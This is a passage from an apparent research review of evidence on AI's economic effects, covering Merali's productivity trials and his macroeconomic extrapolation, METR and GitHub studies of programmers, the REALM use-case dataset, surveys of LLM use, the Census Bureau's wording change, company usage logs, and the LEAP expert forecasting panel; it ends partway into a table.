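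Average earnings per minute can rise a lot while average time hardly changes. If two workers each take 30 minutes to earn $15, both earn $0.50 a minute. If one then takes 10 minutes and the other 50, their average time is still 30 minutes, but they now earn $1.50 and $0.30 a minute. That is an average of $0.90, which is 80% higher. A few people finishing very fast could explain much of Merali's result in a similar way.

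The 81.3% also depends on an odd baseline. It is the adjusted gain, $0.56 per minute, divided by $0.69, which Merali treats as the control group's average. But $0.69 is the constant in his regression, which would normally be the prediction for people without AI on just one of the nine tasks. The control group's unadjusted average was $0.98, and people with AI earned 50% more than that.

Merali estimated how better models affect task time in two ways. When he compared models by release date, each additional year reduced task time by about 8%. When he compared them by training compute, a tenfold increase reduced task time by about 6%, but there would be a 31% chance of seeing an effect at least that large if compute made no difference.

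The table gives his main estimates with 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Group and comparison | Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators, any model or none | Time per task | 187 seconds less | 87 to 287 less |
| Translators, tenfold compute | Time per task | 51 seconds less | 20 to 82 less |
| Translators, tenfold compute | Grade (out of 7) | 0.25 higher | 0.19 to 0.31 higher |
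| Other professionals, any model or none | Time per task | 143 seconds less | 371 less to 84 more |
| Other professionals, any model or none | Grade (out of 7) | 0.60 higher | 0.26 to 0.93 higher |
| Other professionals, model one year newer | Time per task | 8% less | 0.5% to 15% less |
| Other professionals, tenfold compute | Time per task | 6% less | 16% less to 6% more |

Based on the compute estimate for these professionals, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut a 25-minute task to about 22 minutes. The interval runs from 17.5 minutes to nearly 28, so the trial is compatible with either a large benefit from scale or a small loss.

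The 8% a year looks firmer, but it mixes the benefit of having AI with the benefit of having newer AI. Merali gave everyone in the control group, about a third of the sample, a release date of zero months, as if having no AI were the same as having a model from November 2022. Even if all thirteen models were equally helpful, the line could slope downwards because people with a model were faster than people without one. Merali's compute analysis avoids this problem because it included only people who had a model.

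Merali also registered his plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever outcome looks best afterwards. The public registration, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali, 2024), lists productivity by model compute as the main outcome but describes only a trial with translators. He cites the same registration for the trial with other professionals. The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it included the release-date analysis.

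#### Compute and algorithmic progress

Merali used his two estimates to divide progress into a part due to compute and a part due to better algorithms, data and training methods:

- All progress: 0.0069 per month × 12 = 8.3% a year.
- Compute, growing about sixfold a year: log₁₀(6.2) × 0.0608 = 4.8% a year.
- Algorithmic progress, the remainder: 3.5% a year.

In the abstract he puts the shares at 56% and 44%, and in the discussion at 58% and 42%, which is closer to what these numbers give. He acknowledges some uncertainty about the split but understates it. The trial doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from compute, because the interval for compute's effect is wide enough that its share could be below zero or above 100%. The total also includes the control group while the compute figure doesn't, so some of the remainder may be the effect of having a model at all.

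#### Tasks that need tools

Merali classed four of the nine tasks as "agentic", meaning that the worker had to take several steps with other tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on the other five tasks and by $0.34 a minute on the agentic ones, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043).

He also reports that newer models reduced task time faster on non-agentic tasks, by 10.7% a year compared with 4.8% on agentic ones. But when he adjusted for participants' backgrounds and familiarity with AI, the rates were about 10.4% and 9.6%. There is some evidence that AI helped less with agentic tasks, but little evidence that it was improving more slowly at them.

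The models in the trial could only read and write text. People who needed a chart had to make it themselves, so the trial mostly shows that a chatbot is of limited use for work outside the chat window. Merali says the trial may underestimate what AI can do. By 2026, programmers were using agents that could edit files and run code, so the gap he found may already be out of date.

#### A limit on quality

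Grades rose with compute for translators but not for the other professionals. On tasks that needed no outside tools, people with AI averaged about 4.35 out of 7 whichever model they had. Merali also graded 109 answers that eleven models produced without human help. Those grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6.

People apparently improved the answers of weak models and made those of strong models worse. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough to them, and can't improve on answers far better than their own. But they may also have given the model only part of the task, or trusted it less than they should have. If either is true, a company might gain more by changing how its staff use a strong model than by waiting for a better one.

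### From task time to national productivity

To estimate what all this means for the American economy, Merali adapted a calculation that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024 in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu multiplied four numbers:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks.
2. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of those tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of that labour cost.
4. Using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of the tasks.

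The product is about 0.7%, a small gain for a decade. The reasoning comes from Hulten's theorem, which says roughly that making one activity cheaper helps the whole economy in proportion to that activity's share of total cost. If haircuts are 1% of all spending and become 10% cheaper to provide, the economy gains about 0.1%.

Merali kept the first two numbers. In a later version of the translation paper, he replaced 27% with 61.2%, to allow for past and future growth in compute, and 23% with 100%, which gave 6.9%. In the paper on other professionals, he replaced 61.2% with 175%. He derived this from the 81.3% gain in earnings per minute by assuming that task time would keep falling by 8% a year. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, tasks would take 0.92⁵ = 66% as long as they do with AI now, so workers would be 1.813 ÷ 0.66 = 2.75 times as productive as people without AI. This gave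 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%.

Merali assumed that AI would always be profitable, which accounts for more than a fourfold increase over Acemoglu. With Acemoglu's figure of 23%, Merali's 19.9% would fall to 4.6%. Merali points out that the 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to buy cameras, and that the model fees for all his translators together came to less than a dollar. He is right that the vision figure is a poor guide to chatbots, but model fees leave out the expense of connecting a model to a company's systems, training staff and dealing with mistakes.

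A bigger problem is that he used a productivity gain where he should have used a cost saving. The two are nearly equal when they are small but not when they are large, because a saving can't exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive does the same work in 36% of the time, so the saving is 64%, not 175%.

In an economy that costs $100 to run, labour on the affected tasks costs $11.34 (0.199 × 0.57 × $100). If workers become 2.75 times as productive, that labour costs $4.12 and the whole economy costs $92.78, so the same resources could produce 7.8% more. Even if AI did all the affected work for free, the gain would be only 12.8%, provided people wanted the same mix of goods and services as before.

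The 20% figure would require people to switch heavily towards whatever had become cheaper. Economists measure this switching with the elasticity of substitution. Merali's multiplication would be exactly right if the elasticity were 2, which means that when the relative price of the affected tasks falls 1%, people use about 2% more of them relative to everything else. That could be true of some services, but he gives no evidence for it.

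The starting gain also matters. The table below keeps his 8% a year and his assumption that AI is always profitable, and changes only the starting point and whether the mix of tasks is fixed.

| Starting gain from AI | Gain after five years | Merali's multiplication | Same mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.3%, as published | 175% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| 50%, from unadjusted earnings per minute | 128% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
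| 6.7%, from unadjusted average task time | 62% | 7.0% | 4.5% |

The three rows aren't forecasts either. They all assume that 8% a year will continue, although its 95% interval starts at 0.5%, and they apply the results of nine short tasks to a fifth of the economy. But Merali leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research itself, which could make the true gain larger than any figure in the table. The 20% is best understood as one possible outcome, since the trials didn't measure it.

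### Familiar work and longer projects

Merali's participants worked for under an hour on problems he had invented for fictional companies, but much professional work involves a project that someone has known for years. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial of this kind of work in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

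METR (2026) reports that developers working on large projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. Programmers in GitHub's earlier trial halved their time with an older tool, but they were doing a small job with no existing code to understand. People who already know a large project well probably benefit less from a model's suggestions and lose more time checking them.

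METR didn't think its result would hold for programmers in general. In a later note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates are in the opposite direction from the original trial's, which would fit Merali's view that newer models save more time, but both intervals include zero.

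METR considers these estimates unreliable. Some programmers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The missing people and tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates.

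Merali's design is less vulnerable to this problem. A trial that compares a new model with an older one doesn't need anyone to work without AI, and professionals may accept an older model more readily than none. As AI becomes a normal part of work, many professionals may be willing to join only this kind of trial.

Agents also make time savings harder to measure. Some programmers told METR that they worked on something else while an agent was busy, so it was hard to say how long a task had taken. Others said they chose different kinds of tasks when they had an agent. If AI makes it easy to do things that were never worth doing by hand, the time saved overstates the value gained. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey about the tools of early 2026, though it warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

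### More code and fewer finished products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of whether faster work leads to more finished output. It followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. It looked at tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

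Programmers chose for themselves when to adopt a tool, so this was not a randomized trial. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from one year earlier, because someone who seems not to use AI today may be using it privately. People might adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on activity, and the other raised it by 23%, far less than the AI agents did.

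They also found support for Merali's idea that better models help people more. Among early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect on activity rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. The effect didn't rise this way among early adopters of GitHub's 2022 code completion tool, whose underlying model didn't change during the period studied.

But the gains shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing software. With all three kinds of tool, programmers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users install). With code completion alone, lines of code rose by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

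Demirer and colleagues think people have become the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. If 1% more code, with no extra reviewing, leads to 0.5% more finished changes, then in their model even an unlimited supply of code would raise finished changes by only 26%.

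That elasticity is far below the 2 needed for Merali's 20%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one describes stages in making software and the other a choice between kinds of work across the economy. But the bottleneck suggests that large savings on single tasks could add much less to economic output. It also resembles Merali's finding that people with very good models still handed in work of average quality.

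The releases figure is less certain than the others. Demirer and colleagues could calculate it only for programmers who had released something in the weeks before adopting AI, which excluded most of the sample. They followed people for about 30 weeks, but a large project can take longer. They also had data only on public projects, so companies' internal software could show a different pattern.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the researchers can't yet tell which.

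## Surveys and collected cases of who uses LLMs and for what

Open Philanthropy also funded research on who uses LLMs outside experiments, and for what. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Santa Barbara built REALM, a dataset of over 94,000 use cases taken from Reddit posts and news articles. Rethink Priorities interviewed 19 heavy users and surveyed 1,370 members of the American public and 1,963 tech workers. It estimated that by late 2024 almost half of American adults had tried an LLM, but fewer than a third used one for at least an hour a week. People mostly used LLMs to look things up, get explanations and write. REALM is less reliable than the survey for judging how common each use is, because it depends on what people post and what journalists cover.

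### How REALM turns posts into use cases

For *REALM*, Cheng, Ghate and colleagues (2025) started with billions of Reddit posts and news articles from June 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, to December 2024. They got the posts from Academic Torrents, a system for sharing research datasets, and the articles from a news search service. They kept items that named a known model and removed duplicates and unusable text. The name filter probably excluded posts that referred to a model only as "the AI".

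Most texts that mention a model don't describe anyone using it. Two annotators read 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 news articles that had passed the keyword search, and only about 15% did. Cheng and colleagues used these labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model that predates ChatGPT, to sort the remaining items. They accepted some false positives at this stage so that RoBERTa would miss few use cases, and it found 95% of those on Reddit and 94% of those in the news.

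GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then processed the remaining items in four steps:

1. It summarized each article, or each Reddit post with its top five comments, describing how people used the LLM and what their occupations were. It discarded anything that wasn't a use case.
2. It assigned each summary one or more types of use and one or more occupations, and flagged any label it was unsure about.
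3. It reconsidered the flagged labels.
4. It worked out which uses went with which occupations.

Suppose a teacher writes that she uses ChatGPT to draft quizzes and the school secretary uses it to sort parents' emails. The summary should mention both uses. The model might then label the uses as content creation and process automation, label the occupations as education and office support, and link the quizzes to the teacher and the emails to the secretary.

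Cheng and colleagues adapted their fourteen types of use, such as writing and controlling vehicles, from a classification of AI uses in general. They took the fourteen occupation groups from O\*NET, an American database of occupations. They tried finer groups, but posts and articles rarely contained enough detail about a person's job.

Some of the cases have no user, because Cheng and colleagues also counted announcements and advertisements for LLM products that nobody had adopted yet. This probably raises the totals a lot, since 79,000 of the cases came from news articles and only 15,000 from Reddit.

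### How accurate the labels are

The two annotators checked the process at two points. Their agreement scores were 0.89 on whether an item was a use case, 0.87 on the type of use and 0.85 on the occupation. These are high if 1 means perfect agreement, but Cheng and colleagues don't name the statistic. They also write that the annotators labelled the data "collaboratively", and agreement is less informative if the two discussed items before labelling them.

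GPT-4o-mini made more mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared its labels with the annotators' on 1,000 items. Across categories, precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) ranged from 0.64 to 0.87, and recall (the share of true cases that it finds) ranged from 0.62 to 0.89.

The errors don't cancel out when someone counts the labels. The number of correct labels equals recall times the true number of cases, and also precision times the number of labels. So:

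labelled cases ÷ true cases = recall ÷ precision

- For management, this is 0.62 ÷ 0.87 = 0.71.
- For computing and mathematics, it is 0.86 ÷ 0.72 = 1.19.
- For process automation, it is 0.89 ÷ 0.68 = 1.31.

If REALM contained 100 cases from managers and 100 from people in computing, its labels would show about 71 and 119. These ratios may differ somewhat for the whole dataset, since half of the test items came from Reddit, compared with only 16% of all cases. But a modest difference between two occupations in REALM could easily be due to labelling errors.

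### What REALM shows

The number of cases rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The most common uses were content creation (including writing prose and code) and content synthesis (including summarizing). Decision-making, digital assistance and process automation also grew substantially. Cheng and colleagues found few cases from law, sales or manual work.

In the news, people in computing dominated the early cases, and business and management became more prominent later. On Reddit, computing remained the most common field throughout, although interest grew in education and in the arts and media.

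Cheng and colleagues interpret the growth in decision-making and automation as a sign that people increasingly trust LLMs as reliable collaborators. This interpretation is generous because the dataset includes advertisements. A company's announcement of a tool that will recommend marketing strategies counts as a case of decision-making whether or not anyone trusts the tool.

Cheng and colleagues labelled the type of use and the occupation, but not whether the attempt succeeded, so their labels don't capture the patterns of success and failure that Open Philanthropy had hoped to find. The posts often contain that information. In one discussion of cheating, for example, someone complained that students were running AI-written text through several LLMs to make it look human. To find those patterns, a researcher would have to go back to the posts and label the successes and failures.

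### When one occupation posts more than another

Raw counts of Reddit posts about using LLMs depend on how much people post as well as how much they use LLMs. Suppose 40% of 1,000 programmers and 60% of 1,000 nurses use LLMs. Each programmer writes 50 Reddit posts a year, each nurse writes two, and one in every 50 posts by an LLM user describes using an LLM. The programmers would write 400 such posts a year and the nurses 24, even though more of the nurses use LLMs.

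- The 400 programmers who use LLMs write 20,000 posts, which contain 400 use cases.
- The 600 nurses who use LLMs write 1,200 posts, which contain 24 use cases.

Someone counting cases would find almost 17 times as many from programmers, even though nurses are more likely to use LLMs.

Cheng and colleagues try to correct for this. They took random samples of posts and articles, estimated what share of the material came from each occupation, and divided each occupation's number of use cases by its share to get what they call an exposure rate. In the example, programmers write about 96.2% of all posts and nurses about 3.8%. The exposure rates are 400 ÷ 0.962 = 416 for programmers and 24 ÷ 0.038 = 624 for nurses (using the unrounded share). The nurses' rate is 1.5 times the programmers' rate, which matches the true ratio of 60% to 40%.

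But this only works if users in both occupations are equally inclined to write about LLMs, which a count of ordinary posts can't show. If nurses worry about their hospital's rules and mention LLMs in only one post out of 200, there will be six cases instead of 24, and their exposure rate will fall to 156. Programmers will again seem to be the heavier users, by a factor of 2.7.

The correction is also imprecise for small groups. If an occupation accounts for 10 out of 1,000 sampled items, its true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so its exposure rate could be wrong by almost a factor of two in either direction.

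After the correction, business, management and computing fell considerably, while education, healthcare, and the arts and media stayed relatively high. Teachers and artists may have found more uses than the raw counts suggested. But both groups were also arguing about AI a great deal in these years, which gave them more reason to post about it.

### Interviews with nineteen heavy users

Rethink Priorities has published three reports that match Open Philanthropy's description of David Moss's project. All three acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy without identifying the grant, but it was almost certainly the one for Moss's project.

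For the first report, Rethink Priorities interviewed 19 people between April and July 2024. It found most of them through technology forums where people discussed how they used LLMs, and through a data science group in the Netherlands. It turned away people whose uses were too ordinary, such as asking for help with an email. Twelve were data scientists, engineers or technology consultants, and 16 were men. All of them used an LLM almost every day or more often.

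The interviewees mainly used LLMs for:

- searching for information
- summarizing
- explaining
- writing
- coding
- generating ideas
- customer service
- categorizing and analysing data.

The most sophisticated uses came from people who built tools for others. One consultant made a system for an insurance company that received surges in claims after severe weather. The system transcribed each call live, and GPT looked up the relevant parts of the customer's policy for the agent. He said the length of calls might have fallen from about ten minutes to a couple of minutes.

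Estimates of the benefit varied widely. A programmer at a trading firm thought LLMs made programmers about 5% more effective, so a team of 50 might need 48 people. Another interviewee said developers he worked with were finishing some tasks in two or three days instead of four or five weeks. Two people said LLMs failed to give them a useful answer about half the time. One of them still tried an LLM first on many problems because a failed attempt took so little time.

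Almost nobody had a systematic way of checking the results. The most worrying case was a man whose company had moved him into a cybersecurity role he wasn't trained for. He used Google's Gemini to decide what evidence of compliance to request from other teams, and then to judge what they sent. He would have had trouble noticing a mistake at either step. A survey question about whether he found LLMs useful would have shown that he was satisfied, but not that he had this problem.

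Rethink Priorities chose these interviewees because they were unusual, so it warns against using the interviews to estimate how common anything is. It used them to write better survey questions.

Anthropic has since used an AI system to interview many more people, starting with 1,250 professionals. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI* then reported on conversations with Claude users in 159 countries. The larger number makes rare uses easier to find, but these people already used Claude and were willing to talk to an AI about it, so they don't represent the general public either.

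### What the public and tech workers said

Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* describes an online survey of 1,370 adults in November 2024. Rethink Priorities estimated that 47% of American adults had used an LLM and 40% had used ChatGPT. Young adults, men, graduates and people with higher incomes were more likely to have done so.

In a typical week, 56% of adults didn't use an LLM and another 15% used one for less than an hour. Among those who had used one, 61% had used it for search, 42% for explanations, 40% for writing and 31% for play or experiments.

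Only 11% of users reported automating tasks, and the true figure is probably lower because some of them described uses that weren't automation. One had asked for a guide to a two-day trip, and another had told Siri to turn on the lights. A few had set up something closer to automation, such as having an LLM categorize survey answers and enter them in a database.

#### Adjusting the sample

The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. To make the results representative, Rethink Priorities estimated how LLM use varied with age, sex, race, education, income, region and party, and weighted the estimates by each group's share of American adults.

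Suppose a sample has 80 graduates, 70% of whom have used an LLM, and 20 non-graduates, 40% of whom have. Overall, 64% of the sample has used one. If 40% of all adults are graduates, adjusting for education gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%. But 52% is still too high if graduates who join online panels are keener on technology than other graduates.

Rethink Priorities had found severe bias in an earlier sample because Reddit users were much more likely to have tried an LLM. For this survey, it recruited a sample whose use of several social media platforms roughly matched the population's. It still thought 47% might be too high, partly because everyone in the survey had internet access.

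It also compared its ChatGPT estimate with web traffic. About 314 million people visited ChatGPT's site in October 2024, and 14.6% of the traffic came from the United States, which suggests 45.7 million American visitors. Subtracting 15% for children leaves about 15% of American adults. If 40% of adults had ever tried ChatGPT, a little over a third of them were visiting each month. That share is believable, though an outside forecast of 67.7 million monthly users would imply a much higher one.

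#### The tech workers

Rethink Priorities' *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers* covers 1,963 people with backgrounds in programming or related technical work, surveyed between January and March 2025. Of these, 91% had used an LLM for work, but half used one for two hours a week or less, and another 11% said they generally didn't use them for work. Search, explanation and writing were again the most common uses, followed by coding at 51%.

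Rethink Priorities calls this a convenience sample because it recruited whoever was available on two online platforms and had no population figures to adjust the results to. The recruitment may have inflated the 91% figure. On one platform, one way to qualify was to have skill in generative AI engineering, and anyone with that skill has almost certainly used an LLM. The survey's ChatGPT figure of 82% matched a 2024 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, but that survey also relied on volunteers.

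### How the wording of a question changes the answer

In a Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, 47% of respondents had ever used an LLM, and 29% used one for at least an hour a week. Either figure could be reported as the share of Americans who use AI.

Its questions about productivity are another example. Some tech workers estimated that they had become 1.22 times as productive, on average, since they began using LLMs. Others estimated that they would be 0.88 times as productive if they lost access. If LLMs made people 1.22 times as productive, the second figure should be 1 ÷ 1.22 = 0.82. An answer of 0.88 implies a gain of only 14%.

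Among the public, the difference went the other way: answers to the first question implied a gain of 3%, and answers to the second a gain of about 8%. Some of these differences may be noise, because different people answered each version and Rethink Priorities had to convert phrases like "about 25% more productive" into numbers. Still, the differences are a good reason not to treat either figure as a measurement of output, especially since METR found that programmers misjudged their own speed with AI.

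In November 2025, the US Census Bureau changed the AI question in the survey it sends to businesses every two weeks. Since September 2023, it had asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The new question asks about use "in any of its business functions". A furniture factory that uses ChatGPT to write advertisements could reasonably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

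Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the old measure of adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. The new measure was about 18% at the end of 2025. At the earlier pace, adoption would have grown by about one point in those three months, so the new wording probably accounts for most of the other seven points of the increase.

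The effect of the wording change also varied by industry. In manufacturing, the reported rate rose by 159%, from roughly 5% to 12%. In professional services, which include law and consulting, it rose by 47%, from about 23% to 33%. The smaller rise in professional services makes sense because a consultant's written report is the product, so using AI to write it already counted under the old wording. Anyone who joined the two series without noticing the new wording would wrongly conclude that manufacturers had suddenly adopted AI.

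The new series has been much steadier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate of AI use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. By then, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, and under 20% of those with four or fewer did.

#### Firms, workers and workplaces

Surveys can also report different but correct figures because they count different things. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth firm has 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and half its employees use it themselves. Then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of people work at a firm that uses it, and 45.5% of people use it themselves.

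Allen compares three real surveys in this way: the Census Bureau's; the Real-Time Population Survey, answered by individuals; and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, answered by executives.

| Survey | Date | What the percentage counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | November 2024 | Adults who have ever used an LLM | 47% |
| Rethink Priorities | November 2024 | Adults who use one for at least an hour in a typical week | 29% |
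| Census Bureau, old wording | September 2025 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, new wording | December 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Firms using AI, weighted by number of employees | 78% |
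| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Firms using LLMs, weighted by number of employees | 54% |

Allen thinks the survey results vary mainly because the surveys sample and count different things. Large firms use AI more and employ most people, but this explains less of the gap between the two business surveys than he suggests. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues also weighted the Census Bureau's results by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which raised the estimate from 18% to 32%. The executives' figure was 78%, so weighting accounts for only about 14 of the 60 points between the surveys.

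Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they consider worth reporting. Allen suggests that businesses in the Census survey may still be thinking of more substantial uses, because the question used to be narrower, and that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI. About one in ten respondents to the Census survey said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Only about a tenth of the businesses contacted respond, and those that do may not be typical.

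### What companies can see in their usage logs

AI companies can avoid some of these problems because they have records of what people typed. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, but it also included the Harvard economist David Deming. An LLM sorted the messages, and the researchers never read them.

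Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Writing was the most common work task, while programming was a relatively small share of use. According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's blog post about the study's methods, 53% of messages were unrelated to work in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

These results fit Rethink Priorities' survey well. Its respondents named search, explanation and writing most often, and more of them used LLMs in a typical week for personal purposes (42%) than for work or study (34%). Most use is also light across the sources. By mid-2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users who sent over 18 billion messages a week. That is roughly 26 each, or fewer than four a day, and heavy users must pull the average up.

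REALM also shows that writing and summarizing are common, but it gives little idea of how much LLM use is unrelated to work. Its categories are about occupations, and news articles about LLMs tend to cover business and are unlikely to mention personal uses, such as asking ChatGPT what to cook for dinner.

#### The disagreement about coding

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 different work tasks in conversations from November 2025, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations on the Claude website. Most of this concentrated use involved coding. In an earlier report with data by location, Anthropic found that software engineering was the most common use in almost every country and US state.

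Both companies could be right about their own users. Programmers choose Claude because it has a reputation for coding. OpenAI's study covered only consumer plans, so it left out company accounts and software that connects directly to OpenAI's models. A third of the tech workers surveyed by Rethink Priorities used LLMs inside a code editor, and much of that activity wouldn't appear in consumer chat logs.

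Results also depend on whether a study counts people or messages. Suppose nine people each send two search questions a week and a tenth person sends 82 messages about code. In a survey, 10% of them would report using LLMs for coding, but in a log of their messages, 82% would be about coding. Someone estimating how many people might lose or change their jobs would want the first number, while someone forecasting demand for computing power would need something closer to the second.

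Automation differed in a similar way. In just over half of conversations on Claude's website, people learned from Claude, worked back and forth with it or asked it for feedback. Businesses that connected their own software to Claude mostly used it to handle whole tasks. This may be why Rethink Priorities found so little automation, since few members of the public would know which of the services they use run on an LLM.

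#### What the logs leave out

Each company has data only on its own products. It can't count people who use no LLM, and it may count someone with two accounts twice. It usually has to infer a user's occupation from the conversation. If an LLM sorts the messages, the LLM's errors can distort the totals, as GPT-4o-mini's errors distort REALM's.

The bigger gap in the logs is what happens after a session. A log may show that Claude wrote a report, but not whether the user's manager discarded it. Anthropic (2026) added a user survey in April 2026, explaining that it hadn't been able to see Claude's impact outside user sessions. Many respondents thought AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's log-based measure suggested. They may have been using other AI products that Anthropic couldn't see, or overestimating what AI could do.

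Outsiders also can't easily check the companies' analyses, because the conversations are private. Keeping them private is a reasonable way to protect users, but both companies benefit commercially if people believe their products are widely used and valuable. Independent surveys are therefore useful even where the logs are far more detailed.

### Whether random-sample polls now exist

Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts* mentions informal surveys by Business.com and Fishbowl and says that Open Philanthropy hadn't yet seen "rigorous polls with random sampling". This was already a little too pessimistic in November 2023. The Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling, had found in July that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT, and the Census Bureau had begun asking businesses about AI in September. But Open Philanthropy couldn't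 have learned much from either survey about which tasks people used LLMs for or how well the LLMs worked.

Random-sample polls are now fairly common. Elon University's *52% of U.S. adults now use AI large language models like ChatGPT* reports on a January 2025 panel survey by the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The center based the 52% estimate on 939 people, then asked 500 LLM users more detailed questions, with a margin of error of 5.1 points (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025). Brookings added questions about AI at home, at work and in small businesses to a nationally representative survey by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago.

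Elon's result is also a check on Rethink Priorities' online panels. If those panels had attracted far too many technology enthusiasts, Elon's random sample should have produced a much lower number. It produced 52% two months later, slightly above the panels' 47%. The questions weren't identical and use was growing, so this doesn't prove that the panels were unbiased, but it makes a large overestimate less likely.

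Epoch AI now runs repeated polls too. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 adults for Epoch AI in March 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Ipsos recruits this panel by contacting randomly chosen addresses, so people can't sign themselves up. Epoch AI (2026) describes another round with 2,015 people in October. It told respondents at the start that "AI service" meant consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which should lead fewer people to report Siri and their light switches as AI.

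So the complaint no longer holds for the basic question of how many people use LLMs. Open Philanthropy's grant didn't help fix the problem, since neither of Rethink Priorities' surveys used random sampling. Cost may have been the reason, as random-sample panels are expensive and the grant also had to cover the interviews and the tech workers.

The complaint still partly holds for particular occupations, which matter most for questions about jobs. If 2% of adults have a certain occupation, a poll of 2,000 people will include about 40 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be about 15 points. Rethink Priorities had only seven respondents in science and seven in agriculture. Epoch AI removed the industry and occupation columns from its downloadable individual responses, so outside researchers can't use that data to study occupations. To compare nurses with programmers, a poll would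 need to sample hundreds of each and ask them whether the last thing they tried with an LLM had worked.

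## How the expert forecasting panel works

The largest grant from the impacts call paid for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and surveys hundreds of experts about AI roughly once a month. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, and offers prizes for accuracy. The institute mostly reports the median answer, which can hide sharp disagreement. Only about 7% of the experts on its recruitment lists took part. Some of its biggest questions have no outside measure to settle them, so the institute plans to settle them by asking the panel.

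### The grant and the panel

LEAP is almost certainly the panel that Open Philanthropy's grant paid for. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* doesn't mention LEAP by name, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel with the same purpose at the same institute and lists two funders, Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls. It doesn't state how much Falls gave.

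The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years, a year longer than the grant's term. Open Philanthropy also made a much larger three-year grant for the institute's general work, and that money could help keep the panel going.

### Who answers

The institute wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult, so it mostly looked for prominent people. It found computer scientists through citation counts and the top-rated papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Its economists included highly cited authors on technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent American economists. It listed industry experts from among the contributors to leading AI models and the technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. It picked policy experts at random from the research staff of about 60 think tanks and programmes.

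| Field | People on the institute's lists | Took part | Share |
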